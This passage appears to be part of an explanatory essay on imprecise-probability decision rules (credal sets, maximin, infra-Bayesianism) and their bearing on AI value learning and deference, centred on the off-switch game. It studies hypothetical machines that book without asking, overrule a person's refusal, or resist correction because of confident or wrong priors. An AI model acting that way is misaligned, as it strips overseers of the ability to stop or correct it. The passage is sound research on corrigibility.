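The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation shows something wrong with imprecise beliefs. In White's puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, you know nothing about some claim X. Someone who knows the truth writes whichever is true, "X" or "not X", on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side. They paint over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then toss it, and it lands with "X" showing. Your probability for heads was 1/2 before the toss. Now it ranges from 0 to 1, as it would have if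 "not X" had come up.

White objects that the result seems irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads. White also appeals to the reflection principle, which says that people's present beliefs should match what they expect to believe later. If the assistant knows that its range for "quiet" will be 0.1 to 0.9 after either reply, it should apparently have that range already.

According to the encyclopedia, each prior in the set does satisfy the principle. Under the prior with t = 0.9, for example, the probability of "quiet" is 0.9 after a "yes" and 0.1 after a "no", which average to 0.5. Under the prior with t = 0.1, the two figures are reversed. The range of probabilities is the same after either reply only because the priors swap places within it. A "yes" or "no" is irrelevant only if t is exactly 0.5, which the designer has no grounds to assume.

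Hart and Titelbaum suggest that dilation seems strange because it involves learning an "if and only if" statement, and learning such a statement is unintuitive even with one prior. Here, the assistant learns from a "yes" that the person wants quiet if and only if the form asked about quiet.

These arguments make the wider range reasonable as a belief. The assistant knows more after hearing the answer, even though its range is wider, so a narrow range need not mean a lot of evidence. But the arguments don't explain why the assistant should be better off avoiding a free answer.

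### Can another decision rule solve the problem?

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld gave further examples in 2008 of agents that in effect accept a loss to avoid free evidence. Bradley and Steele asked whether sets of priors cause this problem or only maximin does. They explain it by treating the set as a committee. A member with t = 0.9 values reading the reply, then booking the cabin after a "yes" and the hotel after a "no", at 6.75. A member with t = 0.1 values the opposite plan just as highly. Each would want to read the reply if it made the booking alone. But the committee follows maximin and books the hotel after either answer, so every member agrees to leave the reply unread. Bradley and Steele compare this to Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast because he knows what he would do otherwise.

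Maximality gives a milder result. After either reply, neither the cabin nor the hotel is better under every prior, so the assistant may book either. When it looks ahead, it doesn't know what it will do. Under the prior with t = 0.9, there are four possibilities:

| Later bookings | Value in advance if t = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Cabin after "yes", hotel after "no" | 6.75 |
| Cabin after either | 5 |
| Hotel after either | 4.5 |
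| Hotel after "yes", cabin after "no" | 2.75 |

Bradley and Steele count one option as better than another under a given prior only if its lowest value is above the other's highest. Reading the reply is worth between 2.75 and 6.75 and leaving it unread is worth 5, so the assistant may do either.

They proved that learning is always permissible under this rule. The act that a prior ranks first after some evidence is always maximal, so the agent might choose it. The possible values of learning under that prior therefore include the value of following that prior's recommendations, which by Good's theorem is at least as high as the value of not learning. So not learning is never better than learning, in the required sense, under any prior. The result also holds for E-admissibility.

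This guarantee is weaker than Good's theorem because it never requires the assistant to avoid the answer but still permits it to give up value to do so. In the example, the assistant may give up as much as 2.25, since 5 − 2.25 equals the worst of the four possibilities. A maximin assistant would never give up more than 0.5.

Bradley and Steele think no plausible rule can do better. Maximin ranks every pair of acts but violates the independence axiom, and they argue that an agent following any rule with both properties will sometimes give something up to avoid information. The cause is hedging, as in the earlier example of mixtures of holidays.

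Suppose the range is again 0.4 to 0.7 and a travel website tosses a coin. It books the tour on heads and lets the assistant choose between the cabin and the hotel on tails. If the assistant has to choose before the toss, it chooses the cabin, and the arrangement is worth 5. If it sees tails first, it chooses the hotel, because the tour can no longer offset the cabin's risk. The arrangement is then worth only 3.75 before the toss. The assistant would therefore give up as much as 1.25 in value to choose before the coin lands, even though the coin reveals nothing about the person and no range widens.

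### An update that preserves the plan

The maximin assistant loses in both examples because it reconsiders when the news arrives. Suppose it instead compares whole plans before reading the reply on the form.

| Plan | Value if t = 0.1 | If t = 0.5 | If t = 0.9 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin whatever the reply | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cabin after "yes", hotel after "no" | 2.75 | 4.75 | 6.75 | 2.75 |
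| Hotel after "yes", cabin after "no" | 6.75 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Hotel whatever the reply | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Before the reply arrives, maximin selects the plan of choosing the cabin whatever the reply. For an agent that keeps to its plans, free information can't lower the best guaranteed value, because ignoring the information is one of the plans it can choose. But an assistant that reads "yes", updates each prior and applies maximin again will switch to the hotel. An agent is dynamically consistent if its choices after seeing the evidence match the plan it judged best beforehand.

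Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, changes how agents update so that they can keep to their plans. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Kosoy explained that the plan with the best worst-case outcome often hedges across several possible futures. Ordinary updating discards the futures that didn't happen, which removes the agent's reasons for hedging.

Infra-Bayesianism therefore attaches two numbers to each probability distribution μ in the set, a scale λ and an offset b. If f gives the utility of each outcome, a member values it at

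λ × E_μ(f) + b

Before any evidence, λ is 1 and the offset b is 0. After an observation, the agent multiplies λ by the probability of that observation. It also adds to b the probability of the alternative observation times what the plan would have been worth in that case. The agent then chooses the act whose minimum value across the set is highest.

Suppose the plan is to book the cabin and the reply is "yes". Both replies had a probability of 0.5, and after a "no" the cabin would have been worth 10(1 − t). The two options now have these values:

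keep the cabin: 0.5 × 10t + 0.5 × 10(1 − t) = 5

switch to the hotel: 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.5 × 10(1 − t) = 7.25 − 5t

Keeping the cabin is worth 5 under every prior. Switching can be worth as little as 2.75 (at t = 0.9), so the assistant keeps the cabin. Under ordinary updating, the prior with t = 0.1 counted against the cabin because it makes "yes" a sign of company. But the same prior makes the cabin worth 9 after a "no", and the offset counts that value in the plan's favor. A final rescaling returns the values to a standard scale without changing their order.

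The update can preserve a bad plan as well as a good one. If the assistant had planned to book the hotel after either reply, the offset would be 2.25 under every prior. Keeping the hotel would be worth 4.5 and switching to the cabin could be worth as little as 2.75, so the assistant would keep the hotel. The designer has to make sure the assistant compares whole plans at the start.

Another question is why a future that didn't happen should count. Kosoy's favourite illustration is counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it gives you $1 million, but only if you would have paid on heads. Someone disposed to pay gains $499,950 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, they get nothing for paying. An infra-Bayesian agent pays because the offset includes the million it would have received on tails. Critics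 who share Elga's view of the two bets will reply that the agent can no longer get the million, and that a plan made earlier gives it no reason to hand over $100. The average across both outcomes seems more relevant for a designer who chooses the machine's policy in advance.

### Learning which set is right

Kosoy and Appel developed the theory mainly for worlds too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe fully. Each hypothesis is a convex set of distributions, which can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis about an endless string of digits might fix every second digit at zero and allow any digits in between. The agent takes the worst case within each set, then averages across sets using an ordinary prior over them.

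This combines a hierarchical model with credal sets. Suppose the customer is equally likely to have come from either of two websites. Between 40% and 50% of customers from the first want quiet, as do between 60% and 70% from the second. The cabin is worth at least 4 in the first case and at least 6 in the second. These minimums average 5, so the assistant books the cabin over the hotel, which is worth 4.5. Plain maximin over the range from 40% to 70% would book the hotel. The designer can use weights where there are grounds for them, as with the websites, and leave them out elsewhere. According to Kosoy, if the real world fits one of the sets, the agent will learn this and use it.

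*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tested a first working version of an infra-Bayesian agent on small problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses between options. When the agent's set of distributions contained only one, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

In another test, the chance of a reward could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one option and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second option, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It had a better worst case than Bayesian agents whose priors put all their weight on a corner of the allowed region. The researchers point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second option, so the result is only weak evidence against Bayesian methods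 in general.

The test with traps is more informative. One option gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent didn't know which was which. In a "risky" world, the better option also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which option was better but didn't assign probabilities to the world being "safe" or "risky". The researchers measured regret against the best policy for an agent that knows everything about the world.

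| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its regret was about 100 times as high as the Bayesian agent's because it kept avoiding the better option.

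The reported figures also suggest that the Bayesian agent failed only because its prior was extreme. Choosing the trapped option seems to lose about 9.6 on average, while the same option in a safe world gains 0.4. A Bayesian agent that put the chance of a risky world above 4% would therefore avoid the better option once it had identified it. The researchers didn't report results for a moderate prior, such as 50%, which would have been a fairer comparison.

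They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1. The agent correctly took only the closed box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate and took both when it was less accurate. But the researchers gave the agent the full reward structure and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. So far, the method covers only problems with a finite number of outcomes and no lasting changes of situation.

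### A credal reading of AIXI

Sets of priors can also arise inside a theory that seems to use only one. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, weights an enormous range of computable hypotheses by their simplicity and maximises its expected reward. Some of these hypotheses make predictions for a while and then stop, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. The probabilities of the possible next observations may therefore sum to less than 1.

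Researchers have often read the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is equally natural to read it as ignorance. If the predictions give sun a probability of 0.5 and rain 0.3, then on their reading they describe a credal set containing every way of dividing the missing 0.2 between the two. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities don't sum to 1. In this case it equals the lowest expected value over the set, so the agent is following maximin.

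Reading the missing probability as death or as ignorance gives the same values if rewards are never negative and can be zero, because the worst case after the predictions stop is then zero reward forever. Otherwise, the two readings can recommend different acts. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step. A risky action gives 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for successive steps, always playing safe is worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if the missing probability means death. If it means ignorance, maximin is only as cautious as the worst case in its set, which here still gives a reward of 1 per step. The risky policy is then worth 4/3 and becomes the better choice.

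Wyeth and Hutter also show that a policy that is best at the start stays best as evidence comes in, except on histories with probability zero. This holds because their worst case reduces to ordinary expected utility. The agent scores each history that breaks off by its worst continuation, then averages as usual. The form with the unseen question can't be reduced this way, because the same unknown t determines what both replies mean.

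Their version of AIXI can pursue many goals besides reward, which they suggest may help with alignment because a user could specify the goal. They acknowledge that treating missing probability as ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism. The agent knows its utility function from the start, whereas a value learner has to learn it.

### Does learning about values look pointless?

One way to apply infra-Bayesianism to value learning is to treat the person's reward function as an unknown part of the environment. On an online forum, someone new to the theory asked whether this was the right approach. Followers of the theory picture the worst case as the choice of an adversary called Murphy. The newcomer worried that if Murphy always picks the worst reward function the evidence allows, the machine might conclude that learning about values can lower its best case but never raise its worst.

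As a test, the table shows the highest value that the assistant in the holiday example can guarantee with and without a free and truthful answer, if it has to book one holiday outright.

| What the assistant knows | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The person wants quiet or company, with any probability | 4.5 (hotel) | 10 |
| The person may instead hate travel, with any probability | −4.9 (tour) | −4.9 |
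| The person may hate travel, with a probability of at most 1% | 4.4 (hotel) | 9.9 |
| "Quiet" has a probability of 0.5, but the question is unseen and the tour is sold out | 5 (cabin) | 5 |

In the first case, the worry is mistaken. Murphy can choose what the person values, but no reward function here is bad for every act, and the assistant learns which one Murphy chose and books accordingly. The guaranteed value therefore more than doubles.

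The worry is justified when one candidate makes every act bad. If the person may hate travel, the guarantee is −4.9 with or without the answer, so a maximin assistant wouldn't give up any utility to ask. As before, limiting the probability that the person hates travel removes the problem. Minimax regret also avoids it, because the answer reduces the greatest regret from 5.5 to 0.

The last case is more serious for value learning. The infra-Bayesian assistant wouldn't give up anything to avoid the reply, but it gains nothing from seeing it, because it doesn't know what the reply means. It would give up as much as 2.25 to see the question, since it could then book the cabin for people who want quiet and the hotel for the rest, for an average of 7.25. A person's behaviour can be like the reply on the form. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no amount of behaviour reveals how a person turns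 values into choices. If the set includes every possible way of doing so, no plan that responds to behaviour can improve the guarantee. This applies even when the behaviour is a person's decision to switch the machine off in the off-switch game. Value learning therefore still needs normative assumptions, even with a better update rule.

Another participant in the exchange pointed out that the utility function that leads an agent to act well depends on how the agent makes decisions, so the right numbers for a worst-case reasoner may look odd to people. Suppose the person would want the cabin booked, given everything the assistant knows. With a range of 0.4 to 0.7, a maximin assistant will book it only if its record of the person's values puts the hotel below 4, even though the person values the hotel at 4.5. Anyone who checked the record would think that number was an error, and correcting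 it would make the assistant book the hotel instead.

The newcomer replied that a machine that has learned someone's preferences over gambles should assign the same utilities as that person, apart from the zero point and unit. The other participant answered that people don't have a unique utility function to match. If a designer wants people to inspect and correct what the machine has learned, it seems better to record their values as they are and adjust the machine's caution separately, for example by narrowing the set of candidate utility functions. Even then, maximin depends on the zero point and unit of each candidate's scale.

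Hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified may be the theory's most useful contribution to value learning. A designer could assume that a person's choices about noise reliably reflect what they want, while assuming nothing about their choices of food. The assistant could then learn what the person wants about noise without a model of how they choose food. The 2026 tests don't show whether this would work, because the agents either observed their rewards directly or knew them in advance.

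## Whether such agents defer to people

An assistant with a credal set may give up value to avoid learning an answer, even when getting the answer would take no resources. This would be a serious fault if the answer were a person's decision to stop the assistant. Deference means proposing an act and letting the person approve or stop it. The off-switch game is the standard model of deference.

### The off-switch game

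The robot in *The Off-Switch Game* has three options. It can act at once, which gives the human no chance to stop it. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the act and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility, but it doesn't know the utility of the act, U, which may be positive or negative.

In Stuart Russell's example, a machine must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Its prior for U, the utility of booking, is uniform from −40 to 60, so booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If the machine asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses, and the utility is 0. Deferring to her therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

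The extra 8 comes from avoiding bookings that Alice would have disliked. If she approves exactly when U is positive, deferring gives her the larger of U and 0:

value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is strictly better if the machine gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. For example, with a prior that is uniform from −10 to 90, the machine is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, while deferring has an expected value of 40.5.

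The argument requires Alice's decision to depend on her values. If the switch went off at random, as if struck by lightning, waiting could never be better than the better of acting and doing nothing. For a bell-shaped prior with mean μ and variance σ², *The Off-Switch Game* gives the advantage of deferring over the next best option as

σ² × (average slope of the approval curve) − |μ| × P(the human overrules the robot's best guess)

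The slope measures how quickly the chance of approval rises with U. If approval is random, the slope is zero and only the loss remains. The robot's incentive to defer also shrinks when it is fairly sure of the answer or the human chooses badly. Both conditions hold for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

### Does a set of priors remove the incentive?

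Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, raises two objections to relying on this result. One is that a machine may not value learning about people's preferences. The case for deference resembles Good's theorem, which does not cover agents that have imprecise probabilities, give extra weight to bad outcomes, or doubt that they will update correctly. A machine may have such doubts because exact updating is often computationally intractable and physical systems can fail. All three kinds of agent sometimes have reason to reject free evidence.

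This objection fails for credal sets in the game as described so far. Deferring yields the larger of U and 0, so it is at least as good as either alternative under every prior. No other option can have a higher lower expectation. Deferring also has no regret against the best act under the same prior, and it is E-admissible. Dilation makes no difference because Alice's decision takes effect whatever the machine believes afterwards.

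Neth distinguishes this version of the game from one in which the machine receives Alice's answer and then decides for itself. If Alice never errs and the only acts are booking and not booking, the two versions have the same result, because every prior gives the hotel a positive expected utility after a "yes" and a negative one after a "no".

A third option can lead a maximin machine to act against Alice's approval. Suppose the machine's set contains every distribution over hotel utilities from −40 to 60, and a hostel is known to be worth 5. If Alice says "yes" to the hotel, it could still be worth anything from just above 0 to 60. Its worst case is below 5, so the machine books the hostel. A designer can prevent this by making Alice's decision binding.

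### When the person's answer may be wrong

Neth's other objection is that people's answers can mislead. A machine may mishear Alice, or she may lie, deceive herself or have a strategic reason to hide what she wants. Suppose her answer is wrong with probability ε, whichever option she really prefers. Let G be the probability that the hotel is good for her times its average utility when it is, and let L be the probability that it is bad times its average harm when it is. The options are then worth

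booking at once: G − L

deferring: (1 − ε) × G − ε × L

Deferring is better than booking at once when Alice's error rate ε is below L / (G + L). In Russell's original example, G is 18 and L is 8, so the limit is about 31%. With the prior from −10 to 90, G is 40.5 and L is only 0.5, so the limit is about 1.2%. A more confident prior lowers it further, to about 0.01% if the prior runs from −1 to 99.

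This machine still values information in Good's sense. With the prior from −10 to 90 and an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth 39.7, while hearing Alice's answer and then deciding is worth 40, but only because the machine would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth calls this kind of incentive to listen "cold comfort".

Overruling Alice can be reasonable if the prior is reasonable, because her refusal may well be a mistake. The same reasoning can be disastrous if the prior is strange. Neth points out that the game was meant to save designers from having to specify people's values correctly, but that specifying the right prior over those values is presumably just as hard. A wrong choice matters most when the action can't be undone. In one of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange, and a confident machine might carry it out without asking.

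A designer needs to know how often people make serious mistakes, as well as their overall error rate. If Alice's error rate is fixed, she is as likely to refuse a hotel worth 90 as one worth 1. Under the Boltzmann rule, which *The Off-Switch Game* uses, most mistakes occur where little is at stake. With the prior from −10 to 90, deferring is then worthwhile as long as β is above about 0.15. At that value, Alice is wrong about 8% of the time overall, but only about 1% of the time when the hotel is worth 30.

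### Doubt about values and doubt about the person

A designer may be unable to give an exact error rate. Suppose it could be anything from 0 to 5%, and the prior for the hotel is uniform from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40 at every error rate, while deferring could be worth as little as 38.45, so a maximin machine books without deferring.

This machine would give up value to avoid hearing Alice's answer. After a "no", the expected utility of booking ranges from −5, if she never errs, to 11, if she errs 5% of the time. A maximin machine deciding for itself would therefore follow her refusal and not book. Because it can foresee this, it prefers not to ask. A machine that put her error rate at exactly 5% would be willing to ask but would ignore the answer. Neth's objection about learning therefore applies to credal sets once the person can make mistakes.

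The designer may also be unsure of the prior over Alice's values and add Russell's original one, from −40 to 60. The guaranteed value of booking then falls to 10 and that of deferring to 16.7, so the maximin machine defers. The table also includes the case where the designer adds a third prior, from −90 to 10, under which the hotel is probably bad. The error rate is between 0 and 5% in every case. Minimax regret compares each option with the best one under the same prior and error rate.

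| Priors for the hotel's utility | Lowest value of booking | Lowest value of deferring | Value of doing nothing | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 38.45 | 0 | Books | Books |
| The same, and −40 to 60 | 10 | 16.7 | 0 | Defers | Defers |
| The same two, and −90 to 10 | −40 | −1.55 | 0 | Does nothing | Defers |

Doubt about Alice's values favours deference because a booking might be harmful and she could prevent it, but doubt about her reliability counts against deference because she might wrongly refuse a good booking. With the two priors in the second row, a machine using maximin defers until the designer allows for error rates above 31%. If the designer makes no normative assumption about her mistakes and treats every error rate as possible, deferring could be worth as little as −8, so the machine books without asking.

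The third row shows that a machine using maximin can have too much doubt about values. Because Alice might wrongly approve a hotel she would hate, the machine doesn't even propose it, which is safe but useless. *The Off-Switch Game* reports a similar problem for robots with a single prior. In its simulations, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched that of the correct posterior. Adding uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when the robot had more acts to choose from.

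Minimax regret does better in the third row because it selects deferring, which never falls short of the best option by more than 1.55, whereas booking or doing nothing can fall short by 40.5. Deferring is E-admissible in all three rows, since it is best whenever the error rate is low enough. A designer could program the machine to ask whenever deferring is E-admissible. In these examples, it would always ask, giving up at most 1.55 in expected value.

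### A machine that learns preferences first

In the basic game, the machine's prior is given. Benavoli and colleagues added an earlier stage in which the person sends a message listing their choices between pairs of options. The machine uses this list to form a posterior over the person's utility function. It then compares a new option with the one the person would otherwise have, and adopts the new option, leaves things as they are or defers to the person. This is a signalling game, in which one player has private information and the other infers it from a message.

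"The Off-Switch Game" proves that deferring is always optimal if the person is rational and the machine is uncertain of their utilities. If the person sometimes errs and the machine has no uncertainty, deferring is never optimal, because the machine already has a definite view of which option is better and the person can only match it or do worse. If the person errs and the machine is uncertain, whether it should defer depends on how much the person errs and how uncertain the machine is, as in the hotel example. If asking also lowers utility, the machine has less reason to defer, and a machine with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational person.

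Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, giving the machine 30 noisy preferences in each. They compared a single best estimate of the utility function, like that from an ordinary neural network, with three methods that approximate the whole posterior. The machine never deferred when it used the single estimate, but it sometimes did with the other three methods. Those three led to similar decisions, so even a rough approximation of the posterior was far better than a single estimate.

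The simulations don't show what happens when the prior is wrong, because the true utility functions came from the same family of random curves that the machine's model assumes. The theory also assumes that both players know the prior, which Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely in practice. They leave open how the results depend on the prior, and whether designers could build priors that favour deference in high-stakes decisions.

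Benavoli and colleagues did study people who cannot rank every pair of options. In their longer paper, they assume that someone forced to choose between incomparable options weighs two utility functions against each other, with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. Suppose a person's weight on quiet averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.1. They pick the cabin when the weight is above 0.5, about 69% of the time, and otherwise pick the tour. A machine that is certain of the person's utility and treats the tour choices as mistakes will never defer to the person, even though those choices are not mistakes.

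Letting people answer that two options are incomparable partly solves the problem. If the person is rational, no other option is then better than deferring on every utility function. This result is weaker than in the basic game, because deferring may not be better than acting alone on every function. Suppose the person already has the hotel, worth 4.5 on both functions, and the machine proposes the cabin, worth 10 on one and 0 on the other. An undecided person keeps the hotel. The cabin is better on one function and worse on the other, so comparing the two functions does not rule out booking it without asking. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the machine takes no action when options are incomparable, which a designer would have to build in.

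They also reply to the criticism that machines should learn with sets of probabilities. In their view, a machine can use a single precise prior to learn that a person's preferences are incomplete, and the mistake is to assume that the person has one utility function. This answers the worry about incomplete preferences well, but it doesn't help a designer who has no grounds for choosing the precise prior.

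### When the machine and the person know different things

So far, Alice has known everything relevant about the hotel. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025), each player sees something that the other does not. In the paper's main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the machine knows which version the code it has obtained suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

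| Operating system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. The best they can do is approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 7/4 if the machine runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, because the person then knows that a question means new code. The two share the same goal and neither makes a mistake, yet the best plan has the machine sometimes act without asking.

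Being unsure how common each version is doesn't restore the incentive to ask. If the set includes every probability of version 2.0, the plan in which the machine sometimes acts alone guarantees 1.5, while always asking guarantees 0.

Garber and colleagues proved that if the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows, some optimal plan has the machine always defer. If the machine knows everything relevant that the person knows, some optimal plan has it never defer. Between these extremes, telling the person more can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three software versions, the machine always asks when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When the person sees the whole number, the machine runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. The extra information allows a better division of labour, in which the machine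 asks less often.

A natural remedy is for the machine to explain its proposal. If it can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring is again optimal. But if it can communicate only part of what it has observed, letting it send one more message can change an optimal plan from always asking to almost never asking. An assistant that must summarise thousands of facts about hotels in a few lines has this limitation.

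The person's expected payoff is highest here when the agent acts alone. Garber and colleagues argue that a designer may still want to accept a lower payoff in return for more control, because a payoff function may not capture everything people care about. They don't know how often examples like theirs arise in practice. Their analysis assumes that both players share a prior over the facts, and they leave the case of different priors for later work.

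### When there is nothing left to learn

The basic game also treats the person's decision as the machine's only source of information. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges that with other sources, a robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Suppose the machine in Russell's original example could read Alice's diary and discover the hotel's exact utility. Reading it would have an expected utility of 18, compared with 16.7 for asking an Alice who errs 5% of the time. If the diary could be wrong up to 10% of the time, reading it would guarantee an expected utility of only 15.4, so a maximin machine would ask Alice instead. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both the machine's calibration and what other information is available.

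Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a more general objection to the Russell group's programme, the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that defers because it is uncertain has a reason to learn more, and once it has learned all it can, it no longer has that reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure of the colour, so it has a reason to observe people. But if its prior gives zero probability to people not wanting the paperclips, an order to stop cannot convince it that they don't want them.

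In the hotel example, if Alice never makes mistakes, the advantage of asking her is 8 with the prior from −40 to 60 and 0.5 with the prior from −10 to 90. The advantage disappears if further evidence narrows the range to between 30 and 50. If Alice errs 5% of the time, asking her in that narrower range is worth 38, while booking without asking is worth 40.

Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that this is harmless if the machine has learned Alice's values correctly, because it no longer needs her correction. The objection matters when the machine is confident and wrong, either because its prior left out her real values or because her behaviour could not reveal them. People who worry about this want an off switch to protect against a bad prior, but uncertainty derived from that same prior offers little protection. *The Veto Variable* cites a similar argument by Ryan Carey, that a machine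 with a wrong prior over a person's values or rationality can resist correction even within an assistance game.

A credal set helps preserve the incentive to defer if at least one of its priors still gives some probability to the hotel being harmful. Suppose the evidence has narrowed one prior to between 30 and 50, while another still ranges from −40 to 60. With error rates of up to 5%, deferring guarantees an expected value of at least 16.7, while booking guarantees only 10, so a maximin machine keeps asking. But if the evidence narrows every prior in the set to positive values, the incentive disappears, just as it would with a single prior.

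Uncertainty that behaviour cannot resolve does not give a machine a reason to defer either. Someone who has booked group tours for ten years may value company or may be giving in to friends. A credal set can keep both explanations open forever, but both predict that this person will approve another tour, so asking leads to the same booking as not asking. Deferring helps only if the machine can't fully predict the person's answer and has reason to trust it.

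A designer can instead make obedience a separate requirement. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving each act two scores, one for complying with a shutdown instruction and one for the task. The machine considers the task scores only when the compliance scores are tied, so no amount of task value can outweigh compliance, and no prior over the person's values affects whether the machine complies. A fixed bonus for obedience would be less reliable, since four tasks worth 30 each would outweigh a bonus of 100. *The Veto Variable* mentions another approach, from the researcher Paul Christiano, which rewards deference directly during training.

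Strict priority is harder to apply to less definite instructions. Benavoli and colleagues note that a rule against killing anyone, if given strict priority, could forbid a machine to drive at all, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They argue that a shutdown instruction is easier because its meaning is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, as airlines do by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. But besides obeying an order to stop, a deferential machine must decide when to propose an act and wait for a response, and for that it still needs some estimate of how likely the act is to be wrong.
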